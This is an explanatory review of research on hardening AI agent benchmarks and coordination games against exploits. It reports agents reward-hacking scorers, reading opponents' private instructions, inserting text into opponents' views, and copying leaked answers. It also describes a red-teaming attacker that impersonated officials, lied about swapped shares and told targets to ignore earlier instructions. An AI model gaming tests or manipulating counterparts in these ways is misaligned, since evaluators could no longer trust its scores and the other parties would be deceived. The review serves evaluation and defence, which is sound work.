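In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. BenchJack found 219 distinct faults and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary more, so a single method did not work on all of them.

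Most faults affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of faults is a poor guide to how far a score can be trusted. Dozens of faults in single tasks may barely change the average, while one fault in a shared scorer can invalidate every result. Coordination benchmarks that run many games on one server would have the same weakness.

The researchers then had another coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had separated the agent from the scorer better even before the repairs. On others, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, new exploits worked on many tasks, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

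They repeated the attack and repair for three rounds on the four more secure benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The share of tasks open to exploits fell from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means BenchJack found no more exploits, though a different attacker might. It also does not show whether the repaired scorer still accepts honest work.

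### Open to exploits, or exploited

A fault in the scoring software doesn't show that a particular team exploited it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task in which agents had to work out which records referred to the same entity. One agent built a method from the data provided, while the other downloaded the hidden answers from a public site and reformatted them. Both got full marks. Running the scorer in a separate environment didn't prevent this, because the copied answers were correct and arrived in the expected file.

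Zheng and colleagues tell such runs apart by recording events on the host computer, such as what the agent accessed and what reached the scorer. Their system correctly separated vulnerable tasks from actual cheating in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for a detector that read only the transcript. A coordination game could also log every file and network request by each player, since two players who share a hidden folder may never mention it in their messages.

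They also examined six standard ways of isolating agents. Running the scorer in a separate environment removed most opportunities to tamper or read hidden material. None of the six helped when the software treated an error as a success or when the scoring rule did not accurately reflect the task.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

A repair can be too strict as well as too weak. For example, a designer who rejects unusual messages to stop players from passing secret codes might also ban a legitimate convention. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) guard against this with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the scorer to block the hacker's method, and a solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the software discards the repair.

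Before building the loop, they measured the problem on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Three models were given each task's instructions and asked to find shortcuts, but could not see the scoring code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. This is far below the near-perfect scores of BenchJack, which could study the scoring code before designing an attack. Neither figure measures how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to.

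The loop, published in June 2026, ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tested the repairs with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, its attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. Attacks based on publicly reported exploits fell from 62 per cent to zero. The researchers measured this on one task, which uses the same scorer as the others.

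The final KernelBench scorer, however, also rejected every honest attempt. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which did not use the standard method shown in the task's instructions. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of the defences, the scorer accepted 98 per cent of Gemini's honest attempts and still stopped all the attacks. A designer of a coordination game should therefore test repairs with several honest teams that use different conventions.

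On Terminal-Bench, with a language model as the solver, the gains were smaller. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks and from 50 to 39 per cent for attacks based on known exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent. Some tasks could not be fixed. One required the agent to erase a file securely, but inside the test environment the result looked the same as ordinary deletion, so no scorer could distinguish the two.

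### Repairs against stronger agents

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues added a separate environment for the scorer in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). The software copies only the expected output files into it, so an agent can't alter the scorer directly. The loop then repairs both the scorer and the list of files it accepts. Each repair has to pass a review, accept earlier honest solutions and let a new solver succeed.

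The researchers also restated the June audit's result as 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 per cent. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Both versions report the same 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks. The share of vulnerable tasks is therefore less certain than either percentage suggests.

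The table shows what percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, had repaired.

| State of the benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks with sight of the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Scorer separated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
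| Separated and repaired | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation was the most effective measure against known exploits, but it hardly hindered an attacker that could read the scoring code. Fifteen rounds of repair reduced that attacker's success rate to 63 per cent. The rate was 49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many benchmarks publish their code, so the last column is the relevant one for them. A weaker model can evidently make a benchmark safer against a stronger one, though the benchmark remains vulnerable.

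Attacking the scorer again after each repair was worthwhile because each repair changes what is left to attack. In one task, the hacker found a new way round the scorer after each of several repairs. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks in advance and made one repair that passed the same checks, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 83 per cent of the time when it could see the code.

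Luo and colleagues also point out that replaying the old exploit after a repair shows only that one route is closed, and that agents may still reach the same hidden information by another. They therefore run new agents on the repaired task and review every pass. In a game with hidden cards, a designer who has locked the file that held the cards would still need to check whether they appear in the logs, error messages or saved games.

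### Faults planted on purpose

It is often hard to tell from a record whether an agent cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this difficulty by planting the faults themselves. Their Hack-Verifiable TextArena adds a simulated file system to an existing collection of text games. Because the software handles every action, it can record exactly when an agent uses a planted fault.

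In games for one player, the faults are a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's rules. In games for two, one file reveals the opponent's private instructions, and another lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees on each turn. Researchers summarise the results with two measures:

- **Hack rate** is the share of trajectories in which the agent uses a planted fault at least once. A trajectory is a run of consecutive games that the agent remembers, and the main tests used three games.
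- **Hack-free win rate** is the share of games won among those in which the agent used no fault.

The hack-free win rate is P(*W* = 1 | *H* = 0), where *W* is 1 when an agent wins a game, and *H* is 1 when it uses a fault in the game and 0 when it does not.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, all from May 2026 or earlier, on eight two-player games, including Battleship, a blind auction and several negotiations. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

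| Model | Read the opponent's instructions: hack rate | Hack-free win rate | Inserted text: hack rate | Hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0 | 42.9 | 5.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 | 2.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9 | 46.1 | 2.9 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 45.7 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 3.8 | 45.5 |

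Models differed greatly, and more of them read private instructions than tampered with an opponent's view. Gemini was the only one to insert text in more than 6 per cent of trajectories. In a game about splitting $2, Gemini read that its opponent needed only $0.50 and asked for the other $1.50. The hack rates are consistent with 35 trajectories per model, so a single trajectory would change a rate by almost 3 percentage points.

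Opening a file is weaker evidence of cheating than inserting text. The prompt told agents that they had a file system with summaries of past games and did not forbid them to look around, so some may have found the private instructions while exploring. In separate tests on one-player games, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hack rate, but not to zero.

These two-player games involve competition or bargaining, so the rates may not apply to games of common interest, where reading a partner's instructions could help both players and neither would have a reason to object. A designer could plant a file that appears to hold the partner's private observations, and count how often agents open it when the rules require them to ask for that information.

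### Why honest games can mislead

The hack-free win rate can overstate an agent's honest skill because the agent's own choices determine which games it includes. In three one-player games, Roth and colleagues found that most models used the faults more often as the task got harder. An agent that cheats mainly in hard games leaves mostly easy ones in its hack-free average.

Suppose two equally skilled agents each play 50 easy games and 50 hard ones, and when playing honestly each wins 80 per cent of the easy games and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Agent A never cheats and wins 50 of its 100 games. Agent B cheats in 40 of the hard games. Excluding those leaves 50 easy games and 10 hard ones, of which it wins 40 + 2 = 42. Its hack-free win rate is therefore 70 per cent, compared with 50 for A, so readers could mistake B for the better player.

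Comparing agents at each level of difficulty reduces the bias, but some remains if an agent cheats when it is about to lose. Running the same games without the planted faults and counting every game gives a cleaner measure of honest skill.

Luo and colleagues had a similar problem because they calculated cheating rates only over tasks that agents had passed. An agent that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks they had used to compare earlier Claude models. On those 36, Fable 5's cheating rate was 67 per cent, compared with 73 per cent on all 49, so selection explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73 per cent to Fable 5.1's 11 per cent.

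### Leaked answers in team tests

An agent with internet access may find a benchmark's answers even if the scoring code has no faults. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports that search agents found test questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and often acknowledged this in their reasoning.

Teams can find leaked answers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. In the team version, an orchestrator agent could only delegate work to other agents, which searched, read pages and ran code. An improved check later flagged 11 answers that agents had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the team still answered 8 correctly. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the team's score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent to account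 for the other three.

The best single-agent score fell by the same amount, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent, but for a different reason. The check flagged three more answers, and Anthropic marked them wrong without running the questions again. If it had treated the team the same way, the team would have lost all 11 and scored 85.94 per cent, cutting its lead from 2.8 points to 2.2. A fair comparison between a team and a solo baseline must therefore treat leaks the same way for both.

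These counts don't show that teams find leaks more often. The three single-agent cases include only those that an earlier check had missed, while the 11 may be the team's full total. But a team makes leaks harder to trace. An orchestrator that can't search may receive a leaked answer from another agent without learning where it came from, so a designer needs to log the sources that every agent opened, not just the final exchange.

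## Attacking the rules: searching for strategies that score without coordinating

A game can reward the wrong play even when its software has no bugs. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking records unchanged. They make up 38 per cent of the airline section, so an agent that sends only empty replies scores 38 per cent. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note that this is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o, about 35 per cent. The equivalent fault in a coordination game is a degenerate strategy, which scores well within the rules without coordinating.

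### Five strategies to try first

Before testing any model, a designer can run five simple strategies and compare their scores with that of a team that coordinates well.

| Strategy | How to run it | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | every player picks legal actions at random | points come too easily, or players gain by staying out of each other's way |
| Constant action | every player repeats one action or one fixed plan | players don't need to respond to anything |
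| Permanent caution | every player always takes the safest option | failed attempts cost too much, or joint success pays too little |
| One active player | one agent plays its best and its partner does nothing | one agent can do the whole job |
| Scrambled messages | a normal team plays, but the software swaps each message for an unrelated one | the team doesn't need its messages |

A constant action can score high in a game that doesn't require agents to react to one another, such as the fishing version of GovSim, the harvesting game that Yuan and colleagues used. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, so each catches 120 tons in 12 months. They could reach 130 only by emptying the lake in the last month. *Kant-Q* (2026), a training method that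 learns one action for all the agents, also gets 120 tons each. The hard part of the game is settling on the sustainable catch and trusting the others to keep to it.

Always playing cautiously can also be right, as it is for strangers in Cat and Dog. It should do worse in the soft tasks that Tessera and colleagues built into ALEM, which give a bonus for joint action. If a team whose members always work alone scores as well on these tasks as one whose members work together, the bonus is too small.

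*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) shows why a designer should test a game with an idle partner. Training pairs of small language models on Overcooked raised deliveries from zero to 6.21, but one agent did the work while the other idled. The two cooperated only in a kitchen that neither agent could run alone. In another game, Cleanup, high scores came with a real division of labour, so a designer could not distinguish the two cases by score alone.

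Scrambling agents' messages is a more reliable test of whether they communicate than reading the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on payoff tables that changed every round, and let them exchange messages before acting. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, which looked like communication. But the link was about as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one during training. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without. The link arose because one network produced both the messages and the actions, and it almost vanished when the researchers used separate networks.

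Lowe and colleagues also warn against switching the channel off, because a trained network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages were useless. Replacement messages should therefore look like real ones. Repeated runs are also needed to confirm small differences in score. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026), the gap between equivalent set-ups ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points across two random seeds.

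### A faulty game and its repair

Suppose a scout and a carrier deliver parcels, and each parcel belongs behind one of four doors. Only the scout can see which. The scout can send the carrier the door's number, which deducts 3 points from the team's score. The carrier then either sends the parcel back without trying any doors, which earns 2 points, or tries doors until the right one opens. A delivery earns 10 points, minus 1 for each wrong door.

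The designer wants the scout to send the number and the carrier to follow it, which earns 10 − 3 = 7. But if the scout does nothing and the carrier tries the doors in turn, the carrier is equally likely to try 0, 1, 2 or 3 wrong doors first, or 1.5 on average. The team then earns an average of 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which beats the intended strategy.

Raising the penalty for a wrong door fixes this. If a wrong door loses *L* points, the team with the idle scout earns 10 − 1.5*L*, which is less than 7 once *L* is above 2. The table shows the average score per parcel before and after the designer raises *L* from 1 to 4.

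| Strategy | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended play | 7 | 7 |
| Random play | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Constant action | 5.5 | 1 |
| Permanent caution | 2 | 2 |
| Active carrier, idle scout | **8.5** | 4 |
| Scrambled messages | 5.5 | 1 |

In random play, the scout sends a number half the time, and the carrier picks each of its legal options with equal probability. In constant-action play, the scout always sends "1" and the carrier always starts at door 1.

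A much larger penalty would create a new fault, because a team that coordinates with occasional errors could score less than one that sends every parcel back. Suppose the carrier misreads one message in five and then tries two wrong doors on average. The team scores 7 − 0.2 × 2*L*. When *L* is 4, that is 5.4, still more than every simple strategy scores. When *L* is 20, it is −1, which is less than the team would score by sending every parcel back.

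### Profit-driven red-teaming

The five strategies catch only the faults that a designer thought to look for. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, automated it for economic games in March. Their search improves the instructions given to an attacker, which plays against a target agent that stays the same:

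1. **Propose.** Write three variants of each attacker prompt in the current pool.
2. **Play.** Run each variant against the target several times.
3. **Keep.** Retain the four variants that earn the attacker the most on average.
4. **Repeat.** Do this for five rounds and return the best prompt.

The search selects prompts by the attacker's profit, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks or an LLM judge. GPT-5.2 played the attacker against every target.

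In the ultimatum bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to agree how to split 100 points. Each player's profit is its share minus a cost of 30, and both get zero if they don't agree. An even split gives each a profit of 20. The table shows average profits over 20 games, first for the attacker and then for the target.

| Target model | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Attacker's gain | Target under attack | Target with added rules |
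|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

All six targets made a loss on average, although each could have had zero by refusing. GPT-5.2 looks the most resistant, but its average combines games that ended in a deal with games that didn't. The players' combined profit is 40 whenever they agree, and it averaged 26 over GPT-5.2's 20 games, which implies 13 deals. In those 13 games, the attacker made about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. GPT-5.2's result is the least certain of the six, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 25 to 53 for the attacker's average profit.

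The attacker found its tactics without instruction. It posed as an official, invented default settlements, and in one case offered a 95 to 5 split while claiming the display had swapped the two shares. Wang and colleagues say the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics, though in several of their examples it tells the target to ignore earlier instructions.

The attacker also gained in the three other games. One of them is close to a coordination game, since two players each value a project at 70 and must together contribute 100 to fund it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker averaged a profit of 70, so it paid nothing and its partner paid the full 100, a loss of 30.

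To repair the targets, the researchers showed each model the games in which it had done worst and had it write short rules to avoid repeating its mistakes. They added these rules to its prompt and ran the same attacker again. Every target then made a profit in the bargaining game, though less than half of what an even split would give. The test was easy in one respect, since the attacker had not adapted to the new rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most repaired agents also withstand a new search, while a minority need further rounds.

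### Attacking a game instead of an agent

The method attacks agents. Extending it to attack a game's rules, as described here, is something Wang and colleagues did not test. Players in a coordination game share a score, so there is no opponent to exploit. The search must therefore produce strategies for the whole team, and any strategy that scores without coordinating exposes a flaw in the rules.

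Keeping the highest-scoring strategies would no longer be enough to find those that score without coordinating. In the repaired parcel game, a search could find a strategy in which the scout stays silent when the correct door is number 1 and otherwise sends a message, which deducts 3 points. This strategy averages (10 + 7 + 7 + 7) / 4 = 7.75 points, more than the intended one, but it is real coordination because the carrier has to know what silence means.

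The search should instead keep strategies that score well when the software cuts the links between players, for example by scrambling messages or making one player idle. If *J*(*φ*) is the average score of team strategy *φ* in normal play, and *J*꜀(*φ*) is its score with the links cut, the designer wants to know the gap

*G* = max *J*(*φ*) − max *J*꜀(*φ*)

Each maximum is taken over all the strategies the search has found. In the parcel game, scrambling the signals, including the silences, cuts the silence convention's score from 7.75 to 1.75. The carrier that tries the doors alone earns 4 with or without a working scout. The maximum is therefore 7.75 with working signals and 4 with scrambled ones, a gap of 3.75. In the original game, both maxima are 8.5 and the gap is zero, so that game did not require coordination.

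If a game is meant to test whether strangers can coordinate, the two players' halves of each strategy should also come from separate search runs. Otherwise the search can write a private convention into both players. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) offers a way to produce the strategies, in which a language model writes each one as a program that does as well as possible against a mix of earlier programs. The paper concentrates on two-player contests, but readable programs would also help here because the designer could see why a strategy scores well.

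The designer would then repair the rules instead of the agents' prompts and check that honest teams still do well, as in the repair loops for scoring code. After that, the designer would run the search again.

### Filtering games that a model wrote

Language models can also write the games, which makes automatic checks essential. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games, each with a rulebook and code, for $1,162. They trained agents on the games by self-play and applied four filters:

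- **Keywords:** discard games with too many possible actions to train on.
- **Execution:** discard games whose code fails to start, or crashes when random players make legal moves.
- **Time:** discard games that last more than 100 moves or an hour and a half, or that produce errors too often.
- **Beatability:** compare agents saved at four stages of training, and keep the game only if one of them beats another more than 80 per cent of the time. The loser becomes the opponent that language models have to beat.

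Only 126 games survived. When GPT-4o wrote the games, 10 of 1,000 survived, and eight of those were close variants of noughts and crosses. The filters also reduced the share of combat games among o1's games from 31 to 9 per cent and raised the share of number games from 20 to 37 per cent. The researchers played ten of the surviving games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all of them.

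The beatability filter may pass games that are decided by luck. The paper's wording suggests that each pair of agents played six matches, in which case one agent must win at least five for the game to pass. Two equally good agents would produce that result 22 per cent of the time. With six pairs, a game of pure luck would pass about 77 per cent of the time, assuming independent results and no draws. Retesting the chosen pair over many more matches would remove most of this error.

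All these games are contests, so the filters check whether skill matters but not whether cooperation does. For generated coordination games, a designer could replace the last filter with a test of the gap *G*, keeping a game only if a coordinating team clearly beats every strategy found with the links cut.

### Balancing the numbers automatically

*RuleSmith* (2026) goes further and changes a game's rules until they meet a target. Its test game, CivMini, is a small war game between two unequal sides, Empire and Nomads. Twelve numbers, such as the damage of an attack or the cost of a unit, can vary, which gives about 19 billion versions. The target is that each side wins half the games. With *w*ₑ, *wₙ* and *w*_d as the shares of Empire wins, Nomad wins and draws, the loop tries to minimise

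*loss* = |*w*ₑ − 0.5| + |*wₙ* − 0.5| + 0.5*w*_d

In each of 100 rounds, an optimiser proposes a version, two language-model agents play it 16 to 64 times, and the optimiser uses the loss to choose the next version. More promising versions get more games. Under the default rules, Empire won 11.3 per cent of 300 games, a loss of about 0.77 if there were no draws. With the tuned rules, it won 47.6 per cent of 500 new games, a loss of about 0.05.

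The balance depended on which model played each side. The researchers tuned one version for a stronger model as Empire and a weaker one as Nomads. When they swapped the models, Empire won only 6 per cent of games. In another run, which chose versions differently, the loss reached zero during tuning, but Empire then won 57.7 per cent of 300 new games. A low loss over a few games can be luck, so the final test needs games that the optimiser has not used.

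Balance between opponents also doesn't measure cooperation, since a coin toss is perfectly balanced. To tune a coordination game, the loop would have to maximise the gap *G* instead, which again extends the published method. The designer would also need to hold some rules constant. In the parcel game, an optimiser could widen the gap by making messages free, but the game would then no longer test whether agents know when a message is worth sending.

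### What a search can miss

A search that finds no degenerate strategy does not prove that none exists. Suppose such a strategy depends on an unusual idea, and each new candidate has a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Five rounds of 12 candidates would miss it 55 per cent of the time. A designer should therefore report which model ran the search and how many strategies it tried. Running the same search on a version with a known fault, such as the parcel game with *L* = 1, would show whether the search can find at least that fault.

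A repair can also remove the need for coordination. Painting a mark on the correct door would stop the carrier from guessing and raise the team's score to 10, but the carrier would no longer need the scout. A designer who checked only the scores of honest teams would see them improve and think the repair had worked. Measuring the gap again would reveal the problem, because a team with an idle scout would also earn 10.

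Stronger models may be able to score without coordinating even if nobody changes the rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that several agents did honest work on tasks that contained shortcuts, but argues that a benchmark's validity can't depend on agents declining to use them. It calls for a new audit whenever the task, the scoring rule or the software around the agent changes. Coordination games also need an audit for each new generation of models, because a kitchen that is too busy for one weak agent may be easy for a stronger agent to run alone.

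## What a game score says about agents at work

Once a game has survived attacks on its software and its rules, its scores are good evidence of coordination in that game, but they aren't enough to show that the agents would coordinate well at work. Suppose two agents deliver 90 per cent of the parcels in the repaired parcel game, and a company wants to know whether they could run its warehouse together. Concluding from the score that they could takes three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

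| Step | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the game | the agents would do about as well in new episodes, and by coordinating | many episodes, sound scoring, and lower scores when the software cuts the links between agents |
| From the game to similar games | they would do well in other games that need the same skill | results from games with different stories, labels, layouts and partners |
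| From similar games to real tasks | agents that do better in these games also do better in teams at work | game scores and work results for the same agents, allowing for their solo skill |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies an existing approach to machine learning, in which validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test. A researcher states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence on them, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that a score should correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones. If agents' scores in a coordination game correlate more strongly with their solo test results than with their scores in other coordination games, the game probably measures individual skill.

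Good evidence for each step of an argument may still not support its conclusion. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the end of one step has to match the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A study of the parcel game might test a bare model paired with a copy of itself, while a warehouse study tests a finished product with human supervisors. Both studies could be right without the first supporting the second. Reynolds cites companies that advertised that their legal-research tools were free of hallucinations because of how they were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

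Some steps can also pass while others fail. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) audited the capability scale behind a price index for AI services. The scale tracked two outside criteria but failed the check on scoring, because some benchmarks worked differently for models that could have seen them in training. Two versions of the scale ranked models almost identically, but according to the paper, this doesn't justify claims about how far apart the models are.

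### Three meanings of "coordinates well"

"These agents coordinate well" can mean that they are able to coordinate, that they do so by default, or that they do so when they believe the situation is real. To test ability, a researcher looks for the best result across a range of prompts, tools and budgets. To test default behavior, the researcher uses the instructions and tools that ordinary users would supply. To test what agents do when they believe the situation is real, the researcher needs a situation that they don't recognize as a test.

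An agent may pass the first test and fail the second. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever took the safe option in Cat and Dog, yet it wrote programs that worked well together in OvercookedV2. Anthropic drew a similar distinction after its August 2026 experiments. Every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus may be wrong, but the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

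### When the set-up lowers the score

Agents that can coordinate may still score badly because of the prompt, the tools or the budget. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark, in which the software recorded default moves as the models' own choices. Such errors are especially likely with models whose reasoning is hidden, because they may use up their token budget before they answer.

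Such losses multiply in a team. Suppose two agents coordinate in 90 per cent of the games in which both give an answer, but each independently runs out of tokens 30 per cent of the time. Both answer in only 49 per cent of games. If the default move never leads to coordination, the team's score is 0.9 × 0.49, or 44 per cent, though doubling the token budget might be all the team needs. Riedl saw a related problem in the number-guessing game, where agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback.

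Wording can change play as well. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that changing a game's story could dramatically alter a model's strategy, even when the payoffs stayed the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had models play a race to develop AI, reports that presenting the same game in a different but equivalent way could change later actions, and that a model could recite the rules but lose track of the state of play. Before interpreting an agent's strategy, the study therefore checks whether the agent can reconstruct the current state and work out the result of a move.

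But not every weakness comes from artificial wording. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied gaps between what models observe, what they believe and what they do. The gaps remained when the researchers recast the abstract games as decisions by a chief executive. Van Duijn and colleagues also point out that an agent may be reasoning about its own gain, so some low scores have nothing to do with the set-up or with skill.

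### From one game to similar games

Results often differ considerably between games that seem to need the same skill. The copies that Sinishaw and colleagues tested beat the Nash level in most two-player games but mostly fell below it in team games with three actions. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, four models succeeded in 50 to 100 per cent of survival tasks, but in 0 to 50 per cent of coordination tasks and 8 to 46 per cent of trading tasks. An average over all of these would be a poor guide to how a team handles any one of them. The amount of conversation would also be a poor guide, since GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, and came third of the four.

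The order of difficulty among types of task may carry over to new games better than the scores do. In *The Collaboration Tax*, working together reduced all eleven models' performance most on spatial tasks, less on tasks about relations, and least on constraint puzzles. If that pattern held in new games, a designer could predict which tasks would be hardest for a team, but not how often the team would fail.

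### From games to work

Very few studies have directly tested whether game scores predict how agents behave at work. A search of the literature up to 2025 found 32 papers that evaluated several language-model agents together. Twenty-six tested whether agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, and roughly half covered conflict. Only five covered collusion, all through party games. Most of the 32 did not try to reproduce any real-world risk. One person sorted the 500 search results, so the search may have missed some papers, but it suggests that the field relied heavily on games without checking them against work.

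Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, each with two groups of five copies. The same models then worked in science teams. In each run, four teams of two or three agents took turns to describe a dataset, model it, evaluate the model and write a report, on a shared budget. An LLM judge scored the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness.

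Only three of the six games meet the definition of a coordination game. One is the weakest-link game, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, but if one player chooses 0 instead, the others lose 10 each. The other two are collective risk, in which players must jointly reach a target to protect their savings, and the O-ring game, in which one careless worker can ruin a group's output. The remaining three games are closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In the two common-pool games, a player gains by taking more from a shared resource whatever the others do (unless punishment deters it), and in the public-goods game, a player gains by keeping their tokens.

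The table shows by how many percentage points the science results changed when a model's figure in a game was one standard deviation higher and the other measures stayed the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest link | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| More contributed, collective risk | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| More units taken, O-ring | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
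| More taken, common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| More taken, common pool with punishment | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| More given to the group, public goods | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

A model that cooperates more in a game does not reliably do better work, though the games seem to carry some information about the reports. Leaving out the O-ring game, the more cooperative choice goes with a better result in six of the table's 15 associations, a worse result in eight, and no clear difference in one. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games robustly predicts the quality of teamwork, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

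The O-ring result looks the most consistent, but it is hard to interpret. Players take units from a shared pool to improve their own work, so a player who takes nothing contributes nothing. If all ten players take six units, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 54, just over the 50 it needs. If they all take five, each group produces only 23. Taking more is therefore cooperative up to six units and wasteful beyond that. Unless most of the models were taking more than six, the negative figures don't mean that cooperation helps.

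The very large figures for the two common-pool games are also a reason for caution. A shift of 65 points for one standard deviation is too large to be a separate effect on a 100-point scale. The figures are probably this large because models that take a lot in one version also take a lot in the other, so the two figures partly cancel out.

Each model's game results are the same in all its science runs, so the evidence about them comes from 41 models rather than thousands of runs. The analysis uses 11 measures of each model, and its published equation has no term for other differences between models. Its margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, for the same reason as when pairings share an agent. The study also had no baseline of models doing the science tasks alone, which would have separated skill at science from skill at teamwork better than general test scores can.

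The researchers also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They prompted models to think about what others might do, and this moved the models' play closer to the best joint outcome. The same kind of prompt did little for the work in the science runs, where it raised completeness by 2.3 points but did not detectably change accuracy or quality.

Games would still be attractive as a first screen if their scores proved to predict performance on real tasks, because they are quick to run. One sweep of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. A convincing test would fix the prediction in advance, then check it on new models and real tasks.

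### Three experiments closer to work

Researchers can avoid much of the chain by testing agents on tasks that resemble the job. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with three experiments on Claude models.

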